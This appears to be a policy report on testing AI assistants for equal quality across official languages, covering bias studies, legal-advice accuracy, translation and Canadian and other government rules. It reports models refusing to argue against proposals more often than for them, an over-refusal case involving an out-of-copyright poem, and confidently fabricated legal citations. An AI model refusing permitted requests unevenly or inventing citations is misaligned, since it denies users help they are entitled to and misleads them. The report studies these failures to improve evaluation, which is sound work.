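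The language of a test can also change which model looks most neutral. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues ranked their five models from left to right, four of the ten pairs switched order between English and French, and four between English and Spanish. Some of those models had nearly equal scores, so their order was never reliable, but a government still can't pick the most balanced model from English results alone.

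None of these shifts reversed the models' politics, and all five models stayed on the economic left in every language. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which covers 14 languages, reports that changing the language often moved a model by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the Political Compass. But when the researchers told a model to answer as, for example, a left-wing libertarian, it stayed closer to that position than to right-wing authoritarianism in every language.

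### The newest models

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) includes the most recent models in this research. Its October 2026 experiment covers eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The researchers collected 1.1 million replies about short stories in which someone does something acceptable, debatable or plainly wrong. They used up to 105 stories in most of the languages and 45 in French and Korean.

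Switching a model to another language changed how often it condemned the act in a given story by an average of 10 percentage points when it chose between two labelled statements, and by 7 points when it wrote a free sentence. Different models answering in the same language differed more, by 15 points with the labelled statements. Most of a model's moral judgments therefore seem to stay the same across languages, though an average gap of 7 to 10 points could still include serious disagreement on some stories.

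Huang and colleagues also tested whether each model has a recognisable pattern of judgments. In each language, they removed what the models had in common, then looked for the closest match to what remained of each model's judgments. For 39 of 48 combinations of model and language, the closest match was the same model in another language, compared with about five by chance. When the models answered in free sentences, the number fell to 15, possibly because those answers more often condemned or approved an act every time, which left fewer fine distinctions to compare.

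Models from the same developer differed considerably. The correlations between a model's patterns in different languages ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 for GPT-6.1 sol, but from about zero to 0.54 for GPT-6 luna. A good result for one model therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for a cheaper or newer model with a similar name.

The experiment also shows that a tester can easily mistake a difference in how languages answer negative questions for a change of values. A speaker who answers "yes" to "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" may mean that it was wrong or that it wasn't. The convention varies between languages, and French and German have words, "si" and "doch", for contradicting a negative. The opening yes or no conflicted with the rest of the reply in 3.3% of cases after a plain question and 31.3% after a negative one. A program that read only the first word would have recorded many false differences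 between languages.

Even with plain questions, every model tended to say no in every language. On average, a model was 22 percentage points less likely to call an act wrong when asked "Was it wrong?" than when asked "Was it right?" The size of this tendency depended on both the model and the language. An average tendency would lower a yes rate by about 11 points, which is enough to explain many of the small gaps in the Swiss table but hardly enough to explain Mistral's difference between German and Romansh. A tester can remove most of the effect by asking each question both ways and averaging the results.

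### From survey answers to ordinary use

People rarely ask a government assistant to answer a referendum question with yes or no, or to rate euthanasia from 1 to 10. They are more likely to ask what a proposal would change or why some people oppose it. A forced choice also prevents the model from giving a balanced explanation.

Barmettler's study gives a reason to doubt that survey answers predict even closely related behaviour. Besides testing models on the 48 votes, he gave them a Swiss voting questionnaire in German. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but most of them agreed more with centre parties on the actual votes. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which parties it would side with on the votes, though eight models are too few to rule out a modest link. Levy Yeyati and colleagues had a similar result when they replaced the Political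 Compass with another quiz. Differences between languages remained, but they appeared in different models and sometimes reversed.

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use by having models write at length. They tested 11 models from early 2026 in 16 languages, including English, French and German, on 14 subjects such as immigration, health care and climate change. On each subject in each language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of something, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. A typical request was for a news article about climate change that supported environmental policies.

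Software converted the passages into lists of numbers, and a simple classifier learned to tell the two sides apart. It then placed each neutral passage on a scale from −1 (like the passages against) to +1 (like those in favour). Amayuelas and colleagues call the average position of the neutral passages the neutral point.

The wording of the request had by far the largest effect. About 88% of the variation occurred among passages in the same language, from the same model and on the same subject. Of the remaining 12%, language accounted for 62%, the subject alone for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. Almost all of the language effect depended on the subject, so no language leaned consistently to one side. A model could have similar overall political scores in French and German even if its answers on democracy and gender, the subjects where language mattered most, moved in opposite directions.

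This appears to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that the choice of model mattered more than the language, because the two studies measure different things. Amayuelas and colleagues compare each neutral passage with the passages the same model wrote arguing each side. If everything a model writes leans to the left, its neutral passages may still fall halfway between the two sides, and the score will not show the lean. The method therefore probably understates the differences between models. A language gap may also arise because a model argues one side more mildly in French, even if its neutral French passages are no different from its English ones.

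Translation could also explain part of the gap, since the researchers had only one translation of their prompts. To estimate its effect, they compared near-synonyms within a language, such as "about" and "concerning". Changing the language moved the neutral point by 0.28 units, less than twice the 0.16 units from changing the synonym. Changing the model moved it by 0.09. People who rated the passages in four languages agreed only moderately with the classifier on single passages, so the method works better for averages than for individual answers.

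The models shared one bias in every language. A judge model compared passages arguing for and against the same thing and found that 14.5% of the pairs helped one side more than the other. The imbalance was greatest on gender, immigration and climate change, where the side in favour usually got the better text. Passages against were also more hedged in all 16 languages. The researchers did not validate these ratings against human raters, but they reviewed by hand a sample of the cases where judge models disagreed. Two other judge models found fewer unequal pairs, but all three found the same direction of bias.

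Refusals leaned the same way, with the models refusing to write the case against a proposal almost three times as often as the case for it. The researchers confirmed 790 refusals among nearly 74,000 responses, and most of the one-sided refusals came from three of the 11 models. A Swiss voter who wanted help understanding the case against a climate law could therefore be refused more often than a neighbour who wanted the case for it. A tester can check for this by asking for help with each side of the same proposal in every official language.

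## Do models give the same legal advice in each official language?

Legal advice is easier to mark than a refusal or a value judgment because the law usually supplies a right answer. Even so, no published study appears to check a model's full answers to the same request for legal advice in two official languages of Canada, Belgium, Switzerland, Hong Kong or India. Researchers have tested parts of the problem, such as how well models pass law exams, translate legal texts and cite statutes.

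### What has to match

A tester can split legal advice into seven fields: the rule, its conditions, the outcome on the user's facts, the deadline, the remedy, the authority cited and any suggestion to get legal help. For example, a tester could do this with a model's answer to "Service Canada told me on 2 June 2026 that it had refused my Employment Insurance claim because I quit my job. How do I contest this?"

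Section 112 of Canada's *Employment Insurance Act* (1996) lets people ask for a reconsideration within 30 days after the day they learn of a decision, or within any further time that the Canada Employment Insurance Commission allows. According to the Government of Canada's *Request for reconsideration of an Employment Insurance decision*, the person signs a form and delivers it in person or by mail, at no charge, and anyone who misses the deadline must explain why. Service Canada may accept the late request if it finds the explanation reasonable.

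The table marks two invented answers, one in each language, against these sources.

| Field | Correct content | Invented English answer | Invented French answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The user can ask for a reconsideration | Right | Right |
| Conditions | Signed form, in person or by mail | Right | Right |
| Outcome | The user can contest now; whether benefits follow depends on why they quit | Right | Right |
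| Deadline | 2 July 2026, or later with a reasonable explanation | "within 30 days" | "dans les 30 jours ouvrables" (within 30 working days) |
| Remedy | A different officer reviews the claim and Service Canada pays any benefits owed | Right | Right |
| Authority | Section 112 of the Act | Right | Right |
| Legal help | The same suggestion in both languages | Suggests a legal clinic | Suggests a legal clinic |

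The two answers differ by one word, but 30 working days from 2 June run to about 15 July, so a French speaker who relies on the French answer and posts the form on 10 July is eight days late. Service Canada might accept bad advice from a government assistant as a reasonable explanation, but the user would have to know to offer it and would preferably have kept a copy of the answer. If the officer refuses, the user loses the claim without anyone reconsidering it.

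An average score would hide this error, because the French answer gets six of the seven fields right, or 86%. If each field counted as one claim, the two answers would score about 0.86 for consistency on the claim-by-claim measure that Gupta and colleagues used. The researchers got the same score when they translated English answers into Japanese and back, so a tester could easily dismiss the error as translation noise. It is safer to fail the pair whenever either answer gets the outcome, the deadline or the place to apply wrong, whatever the total score. Asking the assistant for a calendar date also helps, since "2 July" and "15 July" are harder to confuse than two ways of counting 30 days.

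The authority field should be scored more leniently. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested legal assistants on 532 realistic questions about Canadian case law and found that automatic grading penalised systems for finding a different document that was also relevant. If the English answer cites the Act and the French one cites the government's page about it, both users can check the advice. A citation should count as wrong only if it doesn't support the answer.

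The official page has no guidance on when to see a lawyer, so for that field a tester can check only whether the two answers match. The responsible department would have to decide what the right advice is.

### When the right answer changes

The marking sheet also needs a date, because the correct answer can change. Someone who loses at the reconsideration stage can appeal, and in January 2026 the government's page directed them to the Social Security Tribunal. Since 1 April, according to the Social Security Tribunal of Canada's *Employment Insurance (EI) appeals*, new appeals go to the Employment Insurance Board of Appeal instead. A model that learned the old procedure may give the same wrong answer in English and French, sending people to a tribunal that no longer takes their cases.

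Even official pages can differ on a detail. According to the Government of Canada's *Launch of the Employment Insurance Board of Appeal* (2026), the old tribunal keeps appeals received "before March 31", but the tribunal's page also includes appeals started on 31 March. A tester who finds such a mismatch should ask the department which page is correct or leave that date out of the test.

The deadline for this second stage is also 30 days. Steps to Justice's *Fill out the Notice of Appeal form*, a guide for the public, explains that these are calendar days, including weekends and holidays, and that the count begins the day after the person learns of the reconsideration decision. A thorough test would cover both stages, because an assistant could easily give the right number of days for one stage and the wrong starting point for the other.

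### The law of the wrong place

The employment insurance question names a federal agency, which makes it clear which country's law applies, but many people leave out such details. Suppose a man in Moncton lent a friend $5,000 and asks in French, without saying where he lives, how long he has to sue after the friend misses the repayment date. The general limit is two years in New Brunswick, three in Quebec and five in France. If the assistant answers with the law of Quebec or France, he may wait too long and lose the right to sue.

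A French answer can be wrong even if the assistant correctly assumes that the user is Canadian, because Quebec has civil law and New Brunswick has common law. An assistant may also wrongly give English speakers in Montreal the two-year limit for suing that applies in several common-law provinces.

*Place Matters* (2025) gives a model legal scenarios with the location set to Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and asks for an answer, a specific provision and a summary of that provision. A Canadian tester could use this design and vary the language as well as the place. On the unpaid loan, the assistant should answer two years for Moncton and three for Montreal in both English and French.

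Suppose instead that the model answers "two years" to every English question and "three years" to every French one. It will be right half the time in each language, so its accuracy scores will show no gap. The tester will see the problem only by comparing the English and French answers for each city.

Models appear to infer location from language. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. They gave each prompt in English and Chinese under three sets of instructions and recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 responses assumed.

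With no added instructions, the models assumed Chinese rules in about 51% of their responses to Chinese prompts and American rules in about 24% of their responses to English prompts. Most of the other responses compared several countries or stayed general. When Wang and Suresh told them to give only one answer, the models used Chinese rules in 53.3% of the Chinese responses and American rules in 74.5% of the English ones. All seven models, which came from both American and Chinese developers, leaned toward Chinese rules in Chinese and American rules in English.

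Telling the models to give one answer raised the share of responses that committed to a single country from 37% to 76% for the American models and from 44% to 72% for the Chinese ones. Telling them to answer "directly and concisely" had no such effect. This is relevant to AI Answers, the Canadian government's trial assistant, because the Canada.ca Experience Office wrote the assistant's instructions to produce clear and concise answers. This evidence suggests that asking for concise answers is fairly safe as long as the assistant may still ask where the user lives or say which place its answer covers.

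The prompts were bare phrases, whereas real questions usually contain more clues. One person labelled all the responses, though a second agreed on 125 of the 150 they checked. Wang and Suresh did not test French. If the pattern extends to Hong Kong, where Chinese and English are both official, residents could get mainland Chinese rules in Chinese and American rules in English, instead of Hong Kong law.

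Asking in English is no safer for Canadians. Wang and Suresh cite a report of accountants having to correct AI tax guidance that applied American rules to Canadian taxpayers. Everyday vocabulary can make this worse in both languages. Many Quebecers call employment insurance "le chômage", which is also the ordinary word for unemployment benefits in France, and an English speaker who writes "unemployment" is using the American name. Test questions should include such words, because the official name of the programme already identifies the country.

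### A poem that was out of copyright

Graders can apply the wrong law too. In the joint test by national AI safety institutes, one prompt was meant to get the models to help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute, which handled the Cantonese version, translated the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by how they would affect Hong Kong immigrants in Canada.

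Eliot died in 1965, and his copyright in Canada expired on 1 January 2016, after 50 years. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges that the prompt was therefore no longer a test of misuse. Helping was right under Canadian law, so a model that refused would have been over-refusing. In the United Kingdom, copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death, so Eliot's work is protected until the end of 2035 and the original prompt still tests for misuse there.

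An answer based on the wrong jurisdiction's law can therefore look like a refusal. If an assistant declines to reproduce the poem for a Canadian because of copyright, the tester might blame overcautious safety training when the model has applied British law. Graders can also make mistakes about jurisdiction. If the English grader applies British law and the Cantonese grader applies Canadian law, they will give identical responses opposite labels, and the test will show a false difference between the languages. Each test item should state the jurisdiction and date graders should apply.

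### Law exams in German and English

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of legal reasoning in an official language of Switzerland. It contains 7,537 questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, some in German and some in English. The researchers later added results for models from early 2026. GPT-5 did best on the long written answers, with 70.2 points out of 100. On average, small models, reasoning models and other large models all scored higher in English than in German.

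The gap between English and German grew as the questions got harder. On multiple-choice questions with four options, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75.2% correctly in English and 64.9% in German. With 32 options, its scores fell to 49.6% in English and 27.6% in German.

The English and German questions come from different exams, so these figures don't show that models give worse advice in German. Fan and colleagues avoided translating the questions because translation can change a legal question's meaning. The models also did worse on Swiss law than on international law, and courses taught in English probably cover Swiss law less often. In the comparison by number of options, Gemini's scores on "interdisciplinary" courses were also 75.2% and 49.6%, so the English questions there were apparently the interdisciplinary ones. The subject could therefore explain the whole gap.

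*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) found that models generally did better in languages whose grammar resembles English, but that on some tasks they did better in some languages than in English.

The exams also don't test two fields of the scoring sheet. Fan and colleagues told the models to assume Swiss law unless the question indicated otherwise, which removed most chances for a wrong-jurisdiction answer. They told the models not to suggest outside legal advice, so the results can't show whether a model refers German and English speakers to a lawyer equally often.

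One sample question shows how a fluent answer can miss a condition. Two people living in Switzerland and one living in France sign a contract with an arbitration clause, and one of the Swiss residents wants to start proceedings against the other. The question is whether Switzerland's act on private international law decides if the clause is valid. The reference answer is no, because the Swiss Federal Supreme Court looks at where the parties to the proceedings live, and both live in Switzerland. A language model confidently replied that the act applies. It explained which country's law governs arbitration clauses without checking whether the act covered this dispute.

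### Can a judge model mark legal answers in both languages?

Fan and colleagues checked judge models against three legal experts, who scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. The table shows how closely each judge's scores correlated with the experts' average, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Judge model | 13 English answers | 37 German answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.79 |
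| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.84 |

All four judges' scores tracked the experts' scores more closely in English. Fan and colleagues regard the differences between languages as minor, because language did not significantly affect how far a judge's scores lay above or below the experts'. But that test measures whether a judge is more generous in one language, and a judge that is equally generous in both can still be worse at telling good German answers from bad ones.

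Thirteen English answers are too few to settle the question. For GPT-4o, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.98 in English and from 0.58 to 0.87 in German. DeepSeek's gap would be statistically significant if it were the only judge tested (p ≈ 0.03), but it is not significant after correcting for testing four judges. A government would need a larger sample, with equal numbers of answers in each official language.

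The experts differed by almost two points on average, so a single expert is not a reliable standard either. A sheet with separate fields should reduce such disagreements, since lawyers are more likely to agree on whether a deadline is right than on whether an answer deserves a six or an eight.

### Does the language matter, or the law?

A model that gives poor legal advice in a language may be weak in the language or in that country's law. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, separated the two by asking about two data protection laws in both Arabic and English. The laws were the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is widely discussed online, and Saudi Arabia's much newer Personal Data Protection Law.

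The test had 60 questions on each law. Some asked which article covers a subject, and others asked whether a suggested article was the right one. The rest had no correct article, and the model was supposed to say so. Alrajeh tested three models that anyone can use for free: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 Super.

When asked which article covers a subject, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time on the GDPR and 7% to 40% of the time on the Saudi law. Asking about the Saudi law in English did not help, and the language of the question made no consistent difference. Over all questions, Nemotron was right 63% of the time in English and 58% in Arabic, Gemini 76% and 65%, and GPT-OSS 55% and 64%.

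The language result is less certain than the result about the two laws. Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned responses because of usage limits. Even for Nemotron, which had the most responses, the test could miss a true gap of 15 points or more between languages. The gap in overall accuracy between the two laws was far larger, at 47 to 60 points.

Alrajeh named the law in every question, which probably explains why this result differs from Wang and Suresh's finding that language strongly affects which law a model applies. Language seems to matter most when a model has to guess the jurisdiction, and much less once the user has stated it. A tester therefore needs some questions that name the place and some that don't, and should report the results separately.

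The traps are also relevant to the employment insurance example. The Saudi law leaves some deadlines, such as the 72 hours for reporting a data breach, to separate regulations. When Alrajeh asked which article of the law set such a deadline, the models invented one in six of nine responses. Canada's Employment Insurance Act sets the 30-day deadline but similarly leaves the conditions for a longer period to regulations. An assistant could therefore give the right deadline but cite the wrong source for the exception.

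A reader would struggle to notice such errors. On Saudi questions that had a correct article, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of it. The models also reported at least 80% confidence in 91% of their fabricated citations. Alrajeh suggests looking up every cited article in the official text before showing the answer, which a simple program can do. That would catch articles that don't exist, have been repealed or deal with another subject, but not a correct article that the model has misinterpreted.

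A model may be unreliable on a small jurisdiction's law in every language. If its training data contained little about the Northwest Territories' tenancy rules, it may give the same wrong answer in English, French and Gwich'in. This error will show up only when the answers are checked against the column of correct answers on the scoring sheet.

### The nearest paired tests

Knowles and colleagues' set of paired English and French questions is the closest thing to a direct test in Canada, though they did not check whether English and French users got the same deadline or remedy. Machine translation narrowed the accuracy gap between the languages, but they warn that it isn't always an acceptable solution.

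*Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers* (2024) gives an earlier example, in which ChatGPT was asked how to open a bank account in Canada. ChatGPT listed ten steps in English and eight in French. The French list left out reviewing the terms and conditions, and the English list left out checking the fees. This was a single question asked once in each language, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

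*Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), a medical study, offers a better design for testing legal advice. It compares diagnoses in English and French and scores the reasoning separately from the conclusion. OpenAI's o3 earned full marks for its final diagnosis 85.8% of the time in English and 86.4% in French. DeepSeek-R1 also showed no significant gap on the diagnosis, but it earned full marks for the internal validity of its reasoning 59.2% of the time in English and 51.1% in French. Llama 405B did significantly worse in French on both measures.

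The same could happen with legal advice. A model might correctly tell two users, each asking in a different language, that they can contest a decision, but give only one of them an explanation good enough to use in the appeal. A test that scores only whether the conclusion is correct would miss this difference.

### Translating the law

An assistant that knows the law in one language could in principle translate its advice into the others. *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models translate Swiss law. It contains more than 180,000 matching passages from statutes, court decisions and press releases in German, French, Italian, Romansh and English. Legal experts scored 200 translations for accuracy and completeness on a 100-point scale, with two experts scoring each one.

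Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, averaged 94.6 for statutes and 89.2 for summaries of leading court decisions. MADLAD-400, a translation-only model, scored 83.8 and 71.8. Automatic scores were about the same in every direction between German, French and Italian. Good models can therefore translate law well between Switzerland's three largest languages, but even a translation that scores 95 can contain a serious error, such as "must" in place of "may".

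Romansh speakers would be less well served. The best models translated well out of Romansh, but every model did worse translating into it, sometimes much worse. An assistant might therefore interpret a Romansh question correctly but answer it in poor Romansh. The experts did not score Romansh, so the Romansh results rely on automatic measures.

The Canadian government's AI Answers team used translation in this way during its trials. The service drafted its answers to French questions in English, then translated them and included a link to a French-language government page. The team did this to make the French answers more accurate, and it should also reduce differences between the two languages. But translation can add mistakes, and the invented answer about "30 jours ouvrables" is the kind of error to look for.

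### Which version does the assistant read?

AI Answers looks up government pages before it replies, so it should handle recent changes such as the new Board of Appeal better. But this makes its advice depend on which documents the search finds and what language they are in.

A search may work less well when the question and the law are in different languages. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) reports that searches of Vietnamese legal texts found the right provisions less often with English questions than with Vietnamese ones. Translating the questions into Vietnamese first removed most of the gap. The main comparison used a different search method for the untranslated English questions, so language may not explain the whole gap.

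In Switzerland, an assistant will often have to answer in one language using a law written in another. Niklaus and colleagues' collection contains over 5,200 federal laws in German, French and Italian, but only 81 in Romansh and 249 in English. An assistant that prefers English sources because its model handles English best would be relying on versions that aren't legally binding and that lawyers on the team found occasionally less precise.

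In Canada, both the English and French versions of the law are binding. If the assistant searches only in the language of the question, English and French speakers get advice based on different versions, so the advice differs wherever the versions do. If it always searches in English, the answers will agree but may be wrong, as they would have been in *Daoust*, where the Supreme Court applied the narrower French text.

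*Khosa* shows that reading only the French text can also mislead. An assistant that read only "sont prises" might wrongly tell someone that the Federal Court must grant relief once they prove their case. That person might then spend money on a case without knowing that the court could agree with them on the law and still refuse relief.

The remedy is to retrieve both versions of a provision, along with any court decision that interprets it. This is easy for Canadian federal law because the two versions share section numbers. In the Government of Canada's *Employment Insurance Board of Appeal Regulations* (2025), for instance, section 17 is headed "Late appeal" in English and "Appel en retard" in French. A program that finds one version can fetch the other without translating anything.

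A model given both language versions of a law may still miss a difference between them, as even Supreme Court judges have. A tester can check for this by asking, in each language, about provisions whose versions courts have already had to reconcile, and recording which versions the assistant retrieved each time. The record separates search failures, where the assistant retrieved only one version, from model failures, where it retrieved both and still followed only one.

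## What should a government require before and after it deploys such a model?

Canadian federal institutions must serve people equally well in English and French, but none of the main federal AI rules sets out how to check whether a language model does so. The rules in several other multilingual jurisdictions mostly concern the language a service is offered in, not the content it provides.

### What Canada requires now

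The Official Languages Act applies to an AI assistant as it does to a clerk. The Library of Parliament's *Official Languages in the Federal Public Service* describes a right to service of equal quality in the official language of a person's choice. Someone who doesn't get it can complain to the Commissioner of Official Languages, an independent officer who reports to Parliament, and can then ask the Federal Court for a remedy. The Act has no measure of equal quality for AI-generated answers, so departments have to look for one in the Treasury Board's rules on AI.

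The closest existing guidance is the Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*. It warns that quality may differ between English and French, "depending on the model, task and prompt", and advises departments to evaluate the output in each language. It also says departments should test for bias before and after launch and offer people a way to get help without AI. But it gives no method for comparing the two languages.

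The guide also treats differences between English and French as a matter of quality, which it covers separately from bias. Its examples of bias concern gender, race and ethnicity. A department could follow both parts, checking that the French is accurate and that no answer stereotypes women, and never learn that the assistant refuses French speakers more often. The advice on automating decisions is more relevant, since it recommends that departments consider whether similar prompts could lead to unequal treatment. But the guide doesn't include an obvious example, the same question asked in two languages.

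The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is more demanding, but it covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions about a person. It applies to a model that helps an officer decide an Employment Insurance claim, but probably not to one that tells the claimant how to contest the decision, even though bad advice could cost the claimant just as much.

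Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments within its scope to complete the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. The score determines how much outside review and human involvement the system needs. As the directive stood in April 2024, a system at the lowest of four levels needed no outside review, while one at the highest needed review by at least two experts and a human to make the final decision. Departments also had to test data and models for unintended bias, but they did not have to test each official language separately.

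The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily with the directive for AI systems outside its scope. The government's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) still refers departments to the directive and the guide on generative AI.

Meanwhile, the government wants to adopt AI faster. On 4 June 2026 it launched a national strategy called AI for All. The strategy aims for $200 billion in additional economic growth over five years, according to *Canada’s new AI strategy and OPC Annual Report* (2026) by the law firm MLT Aikins. In the strategy, the government also promises to speed up the purchase and delivery of AI across the federal government through an "Office of Digital Transformation". The strategy gave no launch date for the office and no details of how it would work, according to the reporter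 Andrews in *New national AI strategy promises more use of the technology* (2026).

### What the Commissioner asked for

Kelly Burke, the Commissioner of Official Languages, published her first annual report on 8 October 2026. Lombardo (2026) reported in *Langues officielles* that Burke wants federal employees to have technology that works in both languages simultaneously and uniformly, and training to recognise linguistic and cultural bias. She criticised the guide on generative AI for offering no way to deal with such bias, which could give English-speaking perspectives too much weight. She also asked the government to adapt the AI tools it acquires so they are equally easy to use in both languages, and to add the Official Languages Act to the laws listed in the national strategy.

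Burke is right that a method is missing, but these recommendations don't supply one. "Uniformly" could mean that the same features work in French and English, or that the same question gets the same answer in both. A department could meet the first standard and fail the second. The recommendations also concern tools used by public servants. Members of the public arguably need more protection, since a public servant who gets a strange answer can ask a colleague.

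The previous Commissioner went further, according to the Library of Parliament, and considered AI a high risk in services to the public unless a qualified person carried out additional checks. Nobody can check every answer from a live assistant before the user reads it, so a department that launches one anyway has to check a sample of answers in advance and keep checking afterwards.

### GCtranslate

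The Government of Canada rolled out its translation tool, GCtranslate, with firm deadlines for adoption but none for accuracy. In May 2026, its *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* made the tool the default AI tool for routine internal translation. The notice requires a professional translator to review translations for ministers or the public, but only "strongly" recommends a review for everything else. In June, the government announced the tool's deployment in *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026).

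By 3 November, the technology site MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) had reported many errors in the tool's first six months. Without an error rate, this doesn't show whether GCtranslate is worse than the free online tools that some departments were already using. The notice would not have produced an error rate either, because institutions had 90 days to confirm that they had adopted the tool but no deadline for reporting how well it translated. The office of the government's Chief Information Officer promised to monitor performance closely and to reassess the policy within two years.

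Errors in Canadian federal translation mostly affect French speakers. The union that represents federal translators says more than 90% of the work is from English to French (The Canadian Press, *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau*, 2026). The Translation Bureau plans to shed 339 employees over five years by not replacing people who leave, although a government spokesperson said the number could change with demand. The union has an interest in saving those jobs, but if the plan goes ahead, fewer professionals will be available for the reviews that the notice requires.

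The notice also does not cover live services. A French web page translated with GCtranslate needs a professional review before the public sees it. During its trials, the federal assistant AI Answers drafted its French answers in English and gave users machine translations that no translator could have reviewed first.

### Other multilingual governments

Other governments have stronger rules about which language a service uses than about whether its answers match across languages. The Welsh Language Standards, which date from 2015, require the public bodies they cover to make their apps work fully in Welsh and to treat Welsh no less favourably than English. Read broadly, the second duty would cover an assistant that gave worse advice in Welsh, but the standards contain no test for answers generated by a program.

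Switzerland's Languages Act lets people write to the federal authorities in the official language of their choice and requires a reply in the same language. Romansh speakers may use any of the regional varieties, and the authorities reply in Rumantsch Grischun, the standard written form. A tester should therefore ask questions in several varieties and expect answers in Rumantsch Grischun. These rules cover only the language of the reply, so an assistant could comply with them and still give the wrong appeal deadline.

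The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating the content of answers. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess eligibility for public benefits, must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Where appropriate, they must also tell the organisations using the system how it performs for specific groups. Speakers of a language could be such a group, but the Act doesn't require a comparison between official languages. An assistant that only provides information usually falls outside the high-risk class, in which case its operator's main duty under the Act is to make sure people know they are dealing with AI.

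### Before launch

A government therefore has to write its own specification. The first item should be a paired test in every official language, using the agency's own tasks. Published benchmarks consist largely of exam questions, moral dilemmas and deliberately harmful requests, so an assistant can score well on them and still be unable to explain a benefit claim. An agency also can't test two languages and assume the rest are similar, because models that did well in French fell far short in Slovenian.

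The agency could take 200 questions from its English records and 200 from its French ones, remove personal details and have a team translate each into the other language. If every question began in English, all the French ones would be translations, and the test would miss subjects that mainly French speakers ask about. If the service is new and has no records, the agency could use questions from its call centre and email inbox. The testers should then add less common but riskier requests, such as questions about drugs or a disputed policy, and legal questions with and without a named province.

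For each kind of behaviour, officials should next set an equivalence margin and a minimum standard for every language. They must do this before seeing results, because a four-point gap looks much more tolerable once a launch date depends on it. Officials who answer to the public should make these decisions, not the vendor or a testing contractor, because they determine how many people may get worse service.

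Even a perfect test result leaves some risk of serious legal errors. If testers check *n* answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. With 300 correct French answers about deadlines, the true error rate could still be close to 1%. If French speakers ask 100,000 such questions a year, up to 1,000 answers could give a wrong date. A department that finds this risk unacceptable could have the assistant display the official text on deadlines instead of writing its own.

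Before they see any answers, local lawyers should write the marking sheet and give a date and jurisdiction for every item. A lawyer from Paris might approve an answer that gives a Quebecer five years to sue, which would be correct in France. Canada needs at least one reviewer who knows Quebec's civil law and another who knows the common law of a province such as New Brunswick. Ideally, each would mark answers in both languages.

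The final report should give separate results for refusals, value judgments and legal advice in each language, with no combined score. A combined score hides serious failures and doesn't show what needs repair. Uneven refusals often come from the vendor's safety training, though the department's instructions can make them worse. Wrong deadlines may come from an old web page or a faulty search, which the department can fix itself. A slanted answer about a referendum might need new instructions and a second review by people from both language groups.

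### After launch

A passing result applies only to the system tested. The vendor may change the model, and the department's changes to the system can matter as much. For instance, the AI Answers team shortened the maximum question length, which probably restricted French speakers more than English speakers.

| Change | Who makes it | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Vendor | Everything, before the switch |
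| New background instructions or length limits | Department | Everything, because a single sentence can change refusals in one language |
| New search method or document collection | Department | Legal advice, including which language versions the search finds |
| New law or procedure | Legislature or department | All questions on that subject, with a new marking sheet |
| No announced change | Nobody, as far as the department knows | A short weekly check |

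For the weekly check, the department could send the same 100 legitimate requests in each language. Suppose the assistant normally refuses five of the French ones, and the department investigates whenever that number reaches 11. If nothing has changed, this rule will trigger an investigation in about 1% of weeks. If the true refusal rate has risen to 15%, it will trigger one in the first week about 90% of the time. The check would usually miss a rise from 5% to 7%, so it can't replace the full test.

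A good model will sometimes fail the full test by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing each time, its chance of passing 12 monthly tests in a row is about 7%. After a failure, the department should therefore run a second test with new prompts and judge the two sets of results together. If it could keep testing until the model passed, bad models would get through.

#### Complaints

Departments should record complaints by language, together with the question, the answer, the model version and the pages the assistant used. Complaint totals alone can be misleading when one language is used more than another. Suppose English speakers have 80,000 conversations with the assistant and make 40 complaints, while French speakers have 20,000 and make 15. The French total is lower, but the French rate is 50% higher (0.75 complaints per 1,000 conversations against 0.5). With so few complaints, the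 difference could be due to chance, but it would justify a closer look.

One dispute can also distort the number of complaints. Rebei (2026), in *Commissariat aux langues officielles*, reported that the federal Commissioner accepted 4,110 complaints in 2025–26, up from 1,163 a year earlier, and that complaints about Air Canada contributed to the increase. A department that saw such a jump in its own complaints would need to find out whether its assistant had become worse or one incident had angered many people.

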